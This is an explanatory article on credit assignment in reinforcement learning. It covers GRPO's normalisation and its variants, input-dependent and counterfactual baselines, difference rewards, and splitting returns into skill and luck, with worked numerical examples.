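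The software assigns fault based on speeds and angles. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a version of nuPlan's rules in which anything slower than 0.1 metres per second counts as stationary. If both parties are moving, the vehicle is at fault when it closes in on a road user within a 60° cone ahead. It is not at fault for contact from a 30° sector behind, unless it was changing lanes. NAVSIM, a related benchmark, uses similar rules. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), a sideways collision is the vehicle's fault if it was straddling lanes or had left the drivable area.

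Excusing collisions from behind makes sense in these tests. In NAVSIM's standard test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react. If the vehicle slows down earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

However, a vehicle can influence collisions that are not its fault. Braking sharply for no reason makes a collision from behind more likely, even in real traffic, and the exemption removes the penalty for that collision. nuPlan also scores how far the vehicle gets compared with the human driver, so needless stopping can still lower its score.

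*ReactBench-AD* (2026), which tests how driving systems react to a pedestrian or car placed in their path, narrows the exemptions from fault. It never excuses a collision as a hit from behind if the vehicle was moving backwards, because a vehicle that reversed into something could otherwise be treated as the one that was hit. It also counts a moving vehicle as at fault for any sideways contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. A stopped vehicle is still never at fault, even if it stopped across the path of oncoming traffic.

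## How does training adjust for tasks of unequal difficulty?

The developer's program, not the language model, draws each mathematics or programming problem from a large collection during training, and the model's chance of success depends partly on which problem it gets. A hard problem lowers the score much as a cold day raises a building's energy use. Unlike a cold day, a problem is easy to repeat under identical conditions, and the most widely used training methods rely on this repetition.

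### Several attempts at one problem

The model receives a *prompt*, such as a mathematical question, and writes a *completion*, which contains its reasoning and a final answer. An automatic checker compares the answer with the correct one, or runs tests if the answer is a program, and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The model's expected reward on a problem is therefore its pass rate p.

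Plain REINFORCE reinforces every part of a successful answer, including wording that had nothing to do with getting it right. This makes the update noisy, which *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a well-known weakness.

Developers used to deal with the noise by training a second network to predict the expected reward, which is expensive for language models. GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024 and Rad and colleagues used in their programming experiment, relies on the model's other attempts instead. If the rewards for a group of G attempts have mean μ and standard deviation σ, an attempt with reward R gets the advantage

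A = (R − μ) / σ,

and the algorithm applies this number to every token of the answer. With k successes, μ is k/G and σ is √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, this gives:

| Successes | σ | Successful answer: R − μ | Successful answer: after division | Failed answer: R − μ | Failed answer: after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
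| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |

An attempt affects the model most when its result is unusual for that problem, such as a success on a problem the model usually fails or a failure on one it usually passes. If all eight attempts get the same reward, R − μ is zero for each of them and the group has no effect on the model.

### Subtracting the mean

The values of R − μ in a group add up to zero, so the model gets no overall credit for drawing an easy problem. Subtracting μ also reduces noise, especially on easy problems. If ∇ log π is about as large for wrong answers as for right ones, the noise in the update depends on the average squared weight that the rule puts on an answer. At a pass rate of p, this average is p without the subtraction and p(1 − p) with it. It falls from 0.9 to 0.09 at a pass rate of 90%, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 at 10%, where most attempts earn zero and so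 already have no effect under the plain rule.

The objective is still the average pass rate, so long as the baseline does not depend on the answer. A *leave-one-out* baseline, which is the mean b of the group's other attempts, meets this condition exactly. GRPO's mean includes the attempt's own reward and so appears to break it. But as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show,

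R − μ = ((G − 1)/G) · (R − b),

so including the attempt's own reward just shrinks every advantage by the same proportion. In the group with one success, the other seven attempts average zero, so the leave-one-out advantage is 1, and seven-eighths of that is 0.875. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. (If crashed runs leave some groups smaller than others, the proportion varies a little, from seven-eighths for eight attempts to three-quarters for four.)

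Developers have to subtract the mean reward μ in the update rather than in the objective. If they maximised R − μ, every policy would average zero, and a perfect model would score no better than a useless one.

The group's mean also adjusts only for the problem's difficulty at the start. Suppose a coding agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug, then happens to open the right file first, which raises its chance to 80%. If it succeeds, every later action gets an advantage of 0.7 before division by the group's standard deviation, although success was by then only 0.2 better than expected. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, in tasks with many steps, this error equals any reward already collected plus the change in expected outcome since the start. The paper calls the error a bias in the estimated advantage, but it does not bias the average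 update, because neither quantity depends on the next action. It does add noise, which a separate baseline for each step would remove.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by σ does change the objective. In a large group, μ is close to p and σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update for a problem becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

The two sides are equal because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the weight the rule gives to a small improvement in the pass rate. This weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 6% therefore counts about three times as much as raising one from 50% to 55%, whereas the two count equally under the plain pass rate.

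The new weights can reverse the ranking of two policies, just as rewarding a heating controller for percentage savings could reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy passes the two problems in a training set 10% and 50% of the time, and another passes them 1% and 62% of the time. The second policy has the higher average pass rate, 31.5% against 30%. But the average of 2 arcsin √p is 1.11 for the first policy and 1.01 for the second, so training with the division favours the first.

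*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular training rules differ in this way. Each maximises some increasing function of the pass rate, at least approximately when groups are large. The last three columns show how much weight a small improvement gets at each pass rate.

| Rule | Quantity maximised | At 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
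|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Divide by the variance instead | log(p/(1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Train on the correct answers alone | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

With only one problem, all four rules have the same goal. A model that passes every problem every time is also the best possible under all of them. The choice of rule matters while the model is still learning, or if it cannot master every problem and has to do worse on some to do better on others. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain pass rate, though they expect the best choice to vary with the context.

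### The argument over the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known criticism of the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They say it creates a "question-level difficulty bias" by giving more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard. Rescaling advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but researchers usually compute one divisor for a whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of the questions unchanged. Liu and colleagues also object to a second division in GRPO, by the length of the answer, which makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), drops both divisions.

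One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and the model reasoned about as well. But the experiment removed the division by length and the division by σ together, and removing the division by length would be expected to shorten wrong answers. The case against dividing by σ therefore rests mainly on a mathematical argument, which shows that the division changes the objective but not that it makes the objective worse.

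It is also debatable whether GRPO gives hard problems too much weight. Per point of improvement, a problem with a 5% pass rate counts 2.3 times as much as one at 50%. But a problem's total update also depends on how often right and wrong answers occur together. In the simplest case, where each problem has one parameter of its own, the total update for a problem with pass rate p is p(1 − p) without GRPO's division by the standard deviation and √(p(1 − p)) with it. The update at 5% is therefore 19% as large as the one at 50% without the division, and 44% as large with it. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), which concerns groups of users with different preferences, argues on these grounds that groups with moderate pass rates dominate GRPO's updates. It proposes normalising each answer's reward by its preference group's past mean and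 standard deviation.

The best argument for dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards is that pass rates on hard problems otherwise rise very slowly. In the one-parameter case with large groups, the pass rate p rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)² without the division and (p(1 − p))^1.5 with it. Going from 1% to 50% therefore takes 30 times as long as going from 30% to 50% without the division, but 11 times as long with it. A higher learning rate would shorten all of these times without changing either ratio.

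Bay and Yearick simulated 150 steps of training on 6,000 artificial problems. They used groups of eight and took the starting pass rates from real data. The quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may come from larger steps, because GRPO divides each update by σ, which never exceeds 0.5, so every update is at least doubled. The simulation also could not measure how much the extra weight on hard problems hinders progress on the others, because each artificial problem had its own single parameter, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all problems.

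The scale 2 arcsin √p also has a statistical advantage. A pass rate measured from G attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/G, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Statisticians have long used 2 arcsin √p because its variance is about 1/G unless p is close to 0 or 1, so an improvement of a given size on this scale is about equally easy to detect on most problems. This is a reason to prefer the scale for measurement, but a developer who wants the model to solve as many problems as possible should still care about p.

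### Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward

The practical effect of the division depends on the mix of problems and the size of the groups. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with pass rates measured from 64 attempts each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated how much problems of different difficulty contribute to the *gradient mass*, the total size of all the updates. The division raises the share from problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%, and lowers the share from problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%.

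These figures assume very large groups. In the simulation, which used groups of eight, the share of the extreme problems was 14.3% without the division and only 17.0% with it. The shift was smaller because extreme problems often produce unanimous groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. The probability of a unanimous group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Dividing by the standard deviation favours hard problems much less at common group sizes than the large-group formula suggests. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all fail is under 1% at a pass rate of 50% but 66% at a pass rate of 5%, so the one success that would earn an advantage of 2.65 usually does not occur. By Bay and Yearick's figures, a problem with a 5% pass rate receives 54% of its large-group update when groups have eight attempts, while one with a 50% pass rate receives 93%. Per point of improvement in pass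 rate, the division then weights the harder problem about 1.3 times as heavily as the easier one, instead of 2.3 times.

The unanimous groups are a larger problem than the bias. Across Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so have no effect on the model. Bay and Yearick checked this by drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts and got 43%. Even with 64 attempts per problem, the figure is 17%. Llama-3.1-8B failed all 64 recorded attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on another 7.2%, so the figure cannot fall below 11.2%.

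DAPO, a training system published in 2025, discards unanimous groups and samples more until it has a full batch of mixed ones. Unlike masking crashed runs, this removes nothing that the update would have used, because every advantage in a unanimous group is already zero. If the replacements are new problems drawn at random, each problem keeps its share of the average update. If the model instead retries the same problem until the results are mixed, a problem it solves 5% of the time will contribute about three times as much as before, while one it solves 50% of the time will hardly change. Retrying therefore changes the objective, putting even more weight on very hard and very easy problems.

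Replacing unanimous groups also takes computing time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO improved the hardest problems fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. Larger groups are an alternative, but no single size suits every problem. A problem solved 50% of the time needs 11 attempts to receive 95% of the update it would get from a large group, while one solved 5% of the time needs 69. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the unanimous groups and gives every attempt within such a group the same advantage. This biases the update, though the paper proves a limit on the size of the bias.

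### Biased estimates in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the mean of a mixed group is, on average, higher than the model's true pass rate when that rate is below 50% and lower when it is above 50%. They consider only mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, because the others produce no update. For example, a mixed group of eight contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 12.5%, even if the model passes the problem only 5% of the time. At that pass rate, the average mean of a mixed group is about 15%. In the groups that update the model, hard problems therefore look easier on average than they are, and easy problems look harder.

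Researchers have concluded that correct answers to hard problems get too little credit. At a pass rate of 5%, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.95 before it is divided by the group's standard deviation, but the average is 0.83 in groups of eight that contain both correct and incorrect answers. After the division, a correct answer in a group of eight can get at most 2.65, although the large-group formula gives 9.9 at a pass rate of 1%.

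For the version without division, the bias disappears when groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are also counted, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. At a pass rate of 5%, a wrong answer should have an advantage of −0.05. In mixed groups it averages −0.145, almost three times the correct value. But only 30% of wrong answers fall in mixed groups, and the rest get zero, so the overall average is −0.044, or seven-eighths of the correct value. Correct answers average 0.83, which is also seven-eighths of their correct value, so the learning rate can absorb the difference. The bias does distort training if the model retries each problem until it gets a mixed group.

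Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect in real attempts by the model Qwen3-4B-Base. From each of two mathematics collections, they took 50 problems that the model had solved in exactly one of eight attempts, and gave it 128 attempts at each. The pass rate was below 12.5% on 24 of the problems from one collection and 15 from the other, so the first eight attempts had not made most of the problems look easier than they were. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns problems with a known pass rate, because choosing problems by their results also picks up easier ones on which the model was unlucky.

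Their correction, called HA-DW, keeps a running estimate C of the model's average pass rate over recent batches. It treats a problem as hard if the group's mean is below C and as easy if it is above. On hard problems it increases the advantages of correct answers and shrinks the penalties for wrong ones, and on easy problems it does the reverse. The multiplier is

λ · exp(± |μ − C|),

with a plus sign for an increase, a minus sign for a reduction, and a constant λ that applies to every answer. If C is 50% and one attempt in eight succeeds, the exponential multiplies the success by 1.45 and the failures by 0.69. With λ at 1.3, the success ends up with an advantage of 5.0 instead of 2.65.

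The HA-DW correction improved results in most of the reported comparisons. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 48.7% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with HA-DW and 46.5% with ordinary GRPO. For a model twice the size, the correction raised the average from 49.6% to 52.5%. Yang and colleagues trained the smaller model five times with each method and found statistically significant gains of 1.4 to 3.2 points on all five benchmarks. Models trained with HA-DW tend to produce longer answers, but HA-DW still led by 1.5 points when both methods could generate the same total number of tokens. Ordinary GRPO with 16 attempts per problem averaged only 47.0%.

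The gains are probably real, but they are weak evidence that they came from correcting a biased estimate. The constant λ multiplies every advantage equally, so it cannot correct an error that varies with difficulty, yet raising it from 1.0 to 1.3 accounted for 1.3 of the 2.2 points gained. Yang and colleagues also compared seven values of λ on the same benchmarks they used to report results, which tends to overstate the gain from the best one. The rest of the gain may come from putting more weight on rare successes, since on one benchmark the improvement was mostly on the harder questions. If so, the result supports keeping GRPO's division, which also raises the weight on hard problems.

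Extra weight on hard problems makes the checker's errors more harmful. On a problem the model cannot solve, a single wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the full 2.65, and HA-DW would raise this further. When Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on some of the hard problems, the average fell to 43.5% for GRPO and 44.1% for HA-DW, so HA-DW lost most of its lead over GRPO.

### Difficulty for the current model

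All of these methods measure difficulty by the pass rate, which depends on the model as well as the problem. If a small model passes a problem 5% of the time and a large one passes it 95% of the time, the problem gets a weight of 4.6 in both models' training, even though it is hard for the small model and easy for the large one. HA-DW's definition of a hard problem depends on the model even more directly, because it compares each group with the model's recent average.

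The problem is an external condition, but the pass rate is not, since a better policy would raise it. In the heating example, if the owner kept re-estimating expected energy use from the controller's own record, the controller would lose its reward for planning ahead. Subtracting the current pass rate avoids this, because this baseline affects only the update and is the same for every attempt in a group. An attempt that does better than the model's other attempts still gets credit, and the baseline rises only after the model has improved.

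Because the baseline moves, the advantages average zero throughout training and can't be used to track progress. A growing share of unanimous groups isn't a reliable sign of progress either. In Bay and Yearick's simulation the share rose towards 100% as the model mastered the problems, but it would also rise if a developer switched to problems that were far too hard. The developer can distinguish the two cases by measuring the raw pass rate on a fixed set of problems.

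A group of eight failures can also have several explanations. The problem may be hard for any model, the current model may be weak at that kind of problem, or the checker may reject correct answers. More attempts by the same model will not show which explanation is right. Results from other models on the same problem can help distinguish the first two, and evaluators use such comparisons to estimate the difficulty of benchmark questions. To find a faulty checker, someone usually has to read the rejected answers.

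## How can a system be compared with what would have happened under the same conditions?

A language model can attempt the same problem eight times, but a heating controller can run through each winter only once. Its owner can still use the record of that winter's weather to estimate the energy use to expect in those conditions, or to work out how much another controller would have used.

### Baselines that look ahead

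An ordinary baseline depends only on the present state, so it helps little when later events dominate the result. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, illustrate this with a program that sends incoming jobs to one of two equally fast servers. The program is given the length of each queue, and its reward falls as more jobs wait for longer. The best rule is to send each job to the shorter queue. But if a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good decision, both queues fill up and the return drops below the average for that state. A bad decision can also look good if few jobs arrive afterwards.

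Their *input-dependent baseline* is the expected return given the present state s and the whole sequence z of external inputs from then on:

b(s, z) = E[G | s, z].

In the server example, z contains the arrival times and sizes of all later jobs. The program could not have known these when it acted, but the baseline can use them, just as the heating controller's baseline could use the day's actual weather. Once the state is known, the action carries no information about z, so the baseline's average contribution to the update is

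Σ_z P(z | s) · b(s, z) · Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = 0,

where the inner sum is zero for the same reason as before. If actions changed the later inputs, P(z | s) would also depend on a and we could not take it outside the inner sum. A service that loses customers when it is slow would break the condition, since its later arrivals depend on its earlier decisions.

A toy problem shows how much noise this can remove. At each moment a walker steps one unit forward or back, a random push moves it m units forward or back, and the reward is the total movement. At the start of training, both steps are equally likely. By Mao and colleagues' method, the variance of the gradient estimate with an ordinary baseline is

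(m² + γ²) / (4(1 − γ²)²),

where γ is the discount, and the input-dependent baseline removes the m². With γ at 0.99, this halves the variance if the pushes are as large as the steps, and cuts it about 100-fold if they are ten times as large. The remaining noise comes from the walker's own later choices.

In the two-server problem, the new baseline cut the variance of the gradient 50-fold and raised the test reward by 33%. Only the learner with the new baseline came close to the shortest-queue rule. Mao and colleagues also tried ten servers of different speeds and a video player that chooses picture quality as the network's bandwidth varies. On both tasks, the ordinary learner did worse than the best hand-written rule, but the new baseline raised its test reward by 25% to 33%, enough to beat that rule.

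The gains were larger for three simulated robots: a walker in gusting wind, a runner on floating tiles and an arm that tracked a moving target. Their rewards ranged from 25% better to three times as good on 100 input sequences that the learners had not trained on. The policy doesn't have to observe the inputs for this to work. The runner had no information about the tiles' buoyancy, and the walker still benefited when the researchers hid the wind from it.

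Learning the baseline was harder than proving it unbiased. A network that read the whole input sequence gave little improvement. The methods that worked ran the policy several times on the same inputs, much as GRPO makes several attempts at one problem. One method kept a separate prediction network for each of ten fixed sequences. The other, which did best, adapted a general network to each new sequence using half of the runs, then used it as the baseline for the other half. The two halves then swapped roles, so that no run helped to set its own baseline. To repeat the inputs, engineers need a simulator or a physical system on which they can reproduce the same disturbances. Separating out luck that nobody recorded requires other methods.

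### Running another policy on the same record

A baseline adjusts the results of actual runs, but with a good enough model of the system, one can also calculate the results of hypothetical runs.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study decision processes in which chance enters only through the external conditions. One of their examples is a shop's stock. If the shop holds x units, orders a more and faces a demand of d, its next stock is

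x′ = max(x + a − d, 0).

If the shop has a record of demand and knows its prices and costs, it can compute what any ordering rule would have earned. This amount is the rule's *hindsight value* for that record. The average hindsight value over all the demand sequences that might occur is the rule's ordinary expected return.

Two rules replayed on the same record face identical demand, so anything that helped or hurt both equally cancels when we compare them. A building's owner could replay one winter's weather in a simulator under both heating schedules, and the 60 kWh swings would drop out of the comparison. But errors in the simulator could still affect the result. If it understates how fast the rooms cool, it may make the wrong schedule look better in every replay, and adding more winters will not correct this.

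Replay can also remove the need for exploration, as in Maran and colleagues' trading example. In the simplest case, a learner makes one decision per round and can afterwards work out what each of its A options would have earned. Liang and colleagues show that if it always picks the option with the best average over k past rounds, its expected loss per round is at most

σ · √(2 ln A / k),

where σ measures the spread of the rewards. Considering a thousand options instead of ten raises this limit by only 73%, because every round tests all the options at once.

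They prove similar guarantees for decisions over many steps, including problems with continuous quantities such as stored energy, which Maran and colleagues' tables could not handle. The continuous case requires features that describe the value of each stock level well. In experiments on small artificial problems and on a simulated store that trades at changing prices, learners that never explored did better than those given an exploration bonus.

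These guarantees require the learner to know how its actions affect the stock and the reward. Liang and colleagues prove that if either effect is unknown, every learner that never explores will have losses on some problem that grow in proportion to the number of runs.

Replay can also show what it costs to depart from a plan. A trained inventory policy recommends an order but does not give the cost of buying more or less, which a company needs to know when a supplier offers a one-off discount or several products share limited capacity. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (Maggiar, 2026) starts from a policy trained on stored demand histories and fits a second model to the costs of other orders.

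The record must contain the external condition itself, and many business records do not. Suppose a bakery buys loaves for 2 and sells them for 5, and unsold loaves are worthless. Demand, the external condition, is 10 loaves on half the days and 30 on the rest. If the bakery has always ordered 10, it has sold 10 every day, because it cannot sell more than it orders, and its sales record looks like a steady demand for 10. In a replay of that record, ordering 30 would appear to lose 10 a day, but it actually earns an average of 40 a day, while ordering 10 earns only 30.

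### Plans made with knowledge of the future

Once the bakery has a proper record of demand, it can work out the perfect order for each past day.

| Order | Profit, demand of 10 | Profit, demand of 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always 30 | −10 | 90 | 40 |
| Perfect order for each day | 30 | 90 | 60 |

The perfect orders are an unfair standard because they use information the baker did not have. If nothing predicts demand, 40 is the best average anyone can achieve, so an owner who expected 60 would be dissatisfied with every baker.

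Subtracting the perfect profit from each rule's profit leaves the two rules 10 apart. Dividing by the perfect profit reverses their ranking, because always ordering 10 then averages 67% and always ordering 30 averages only 33%. Rewarding percentage savings reversed the ranking of the heating schedules in the same way.

Planning with perfect hindsight can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose a second supplier charges 2.5 a loaf but delivers during the day, once demand is clear. The bakery would earn an average of 50 with this supplier and at best 40 with the first. But if a planner rates each supplier by what the best order for each past day would have earned, the first scores 60 and is chosen. This calculation assumes that the bakery already knows the demand, so the second supplier's later delivery adds nothing to its rating. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work by Sinclair and others,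 which bounds the loss from such planning in terms of a *hindsight bias* that varies from problem to problem. A fair replay gives each rule only the information it would have had at the time.

### Reusing an agent's random choices

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so two runs of the same agent can differ even when external conditions are the same. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a search query helped an agent answer a question. If the developer re-runs the episode with a different query, the agent's later random choices also change, and these may affect the answer more than the query does.

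Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, change the query and reuse the random numbers behind those later choices. They label each number by turn and line, so that a longer query does not change which numbers are used afterwards. Each run is still an ordinary sample of the agent's behaviour, so the average difference between the two runs is unbiased even if their later choices soon diverge.

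Using the same random numbers in both runs of a pair reduces the number of re-runs needed. Suppose one query leads to a correct answer 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. With independent random numbers, the difference between the two outcomes has a variance of 0.495, and 198 pairs are needed before the true gap equals two standard errors. If sharing works perfectly, the outcomes differ only in the 10% of cases where the first query succeeds and the second fails, so the variance falls to 0.09 and 36 pairs are enough.

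Surio and colleagues tested the method on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. It credited 6.9% of decisions in the wrong direction, compared with 21.7% for independent re-runs. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 42.7% exact answers on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.4% under GRPO. A rival method that generated the same amount of text in training, but re-ran episodes with fresh random numbers, reached 40.3%. The gap between 42.7% and 40.3% is the best evidence for sharing the random numbers, although the method also chooses more carefully which decisions to re-run. The method works only if the agent's tools give the same output for the same input, so developers have to store the results of live web searches.

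### Other agents as conditions

When several agents work as a team, each one's result depends on what the others do. From one agent's point of view, the others' simultaneous actions are like the weather. A *difference reward* compares the team's result with what it would have been if this agent had taken some default action:

Dᵢ = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by the default).

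Suppose three robots can inspect site A, worth 10 to the team, site B, worth 6, or site C, worth 4. A second robot at the same site adds nothing. Robots 1 and 2 go to A and robot 3 goes to B, so the team earns 16. Each robot's difference reward is the team's total minus what the team would have earned if that robot had stayed at the depot, which is the default. Robots 1 and 2 each get 0, because the other would have covered site A anyway, and robot 3 gets 6. If robot 1 had gone to C instead, the team would have earned 20 and robot 1's difference reward would have been 4. The team's total and robot 1's reward both rise by 4 because the subtracted amount does not depend on robot 1's own action.

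Difference rewards do not divide the team's result among its members. Here they add up to 6, although the team earned 16. Robots 1 and 2 each look dispensable because the other is there, but an owner who retired both for that reason would lose the 10 from site A.

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested the idea on 168 simulated agents that each picked one night a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors was worth y · e^(−y/6) to the group, which peaks at six visitors. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

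In a typical week late in training, agents with difference rewards reached this arrangement. Agents that all received the group's total earned about 6.0, and agents that split each night's value equally earned about 3.3. Under an equal split, an agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing. It can get 0.31 by moving to one of the good nights, even though this lowers the group's total by 0.03. With a difference reward, it would get −0.03 for the same move. Agents rewarded with the group's total eventually found the best arrangement too, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards, because each agent's own effect was hard to detect among the choices of 167 others.

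The default action needs some justification. If the default in the robot example were a trip to site C, the rewards would be −4, −4 and 2 instead of 0, 0 and 6. Each robot's best choice would stay the same, but an owner deciding which robots to keep would see quite different scores. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, so nobody has to choose it by hand.

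Difference rewards also usually require a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replace the simulator with a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the team's return from the full state and everyone's actions. Their method, COMA, also replaces the single default with an average over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often its policy would take them. The advantage of agent i's action is

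Aᵢ = Q(s, all actions) − Σ πᵢ(a′) · Q(s, all actions, with agent i's replaced by a′),

where Q is the critic's prediction and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. If robot 1 picks site A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the team averages 17 with the other robots' choices held fixed. Going to A then has an advantage of −1 and going to C an advantage of +3. The average does not depend on the action the robot actually took, so COMA adjusts the update and leaves the team's goal unchanged.

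Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings. This was demanding because researchers could not restore the game to an earlier state and try another action. The table gives average win rates late in training.

| Battle | Better of two independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
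| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

The two middle columns differ only in the baseline. COMA's baseline did better in all four battles, by 4 to 10 points, though the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in three of them. In most battles, using a central critic made a larger difference than the choice of baseline. In the last battle, the hand-written rule beat every learned method.

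For a team of language models, a natural baseline is sometimes the result with one member left out. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains one model to think about a problem and another to solve it. The thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the solver gets without seeing the thinker's text. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) instead describes trying alternative contributions from the same point in the conversation and continuing each one to the final reward. Both methods use extra runs rather than guesswork to estimate what would have happened. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the computation needed to estimate the effect of individual messages grows with their number and the length of the conversation.

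### Retention compared with a prediction

Researchers cannot rerun a person's week with different videos to compare what happens. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained the recommender of the Chinese app Kuaishou to bring users back sooner. The time until a user returns also depends on social events, the day of the week and the user's habits, so they divided the actual return time by a predicted return time, capped the ratio at 3 and trained the system to minimise the result.

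The prediction uses a model's estimate of the probability p that the user will return within a threshold T, set so that 60% of return times fall below it. The predicted time is (1 − p) · T, which is a lower bound on the expected time if p is accurate. If T is 10 hours, the predicted time is 1 hour for a user with p = 0.9 and 5 hours for one with p = 0.5. Returning an hour sooner lowers the ratio by 1 for the first user but only 0.2 for the second, so dividing by the predicted time reduces noise but also changes the goal, by giving more weight to users expected to return sooner. Cai and colleagues trained separate policies for highly active and less active users, which stops the first group from dominating the second, but the weights are still uneven within each group.

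In a live test, Cai and colleagues randomly assigned users to the new system or to a standard method for tuning the ranking of videos. After about 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often. The number of daily users was 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. The gains are small, but Cai and colleagues report that a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on platforms of this size. The new system also differed in how it explored, used immediate feedback and kept training stable, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from dividing by a prediction.

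Both groups used the app on the same days, so a holiday or a news story affected both, and random assignment made the users similar on average. The comparison between the two systems therefore did not depend on the prediction. A company with millions of users can compare two recommenders this way without a simulator or a record of the conditions.

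## How can an outcome be split into skill and luck?

Developers often have only the system's observations, actions and rewards, with no labels showing which part of the outcome was external. They lack a record of the external conditions and a randomly assigned comparison group like Kuaishou's. They can still split the outcome if they can estimate, at each point in a run, how much further reward the system will receive on average.

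### Changes in the expected return

In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) count a change in the expected return as skill if the system's action caused it, and as luck if the environment's response did. In their lottery example, two people each buy a ticket and one wins a million dollars. Her choice of numbers led to the prize, but the other person's numbers had the same expected value, so we call the win luck. In a longer task, choices and chance events alternate, so they treat the environment as a second player whose moves determine which situation comes next.

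Write V(s) for the return the current policy can expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) for the return it can expect once it has taken action a there. If the reward is r, the next situation is s′ and the discount is γ, then

skill: A = Q(s, a) − V(s)

luck: B = r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a).

The skill term is the advantage, as defined earlier. The two terms add up to r + γ · V(s′) − V(s). Over a whole run, each later V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave

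return = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ · (Aₜ + Bₜ),

where s₀ is the starting situation. (Similar accounting can take the luck of the cards out of poker scores.) This form of the luck term comes from Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The 2024 version leaves out random rewards and covers only the luck of which situation comes next.

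Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 6, so the policy's expected return is 5.5.

| Choice and result | Return | Starting expectation | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble, wins | 10 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +4 |
| Gamble, loses | 0 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −6 |

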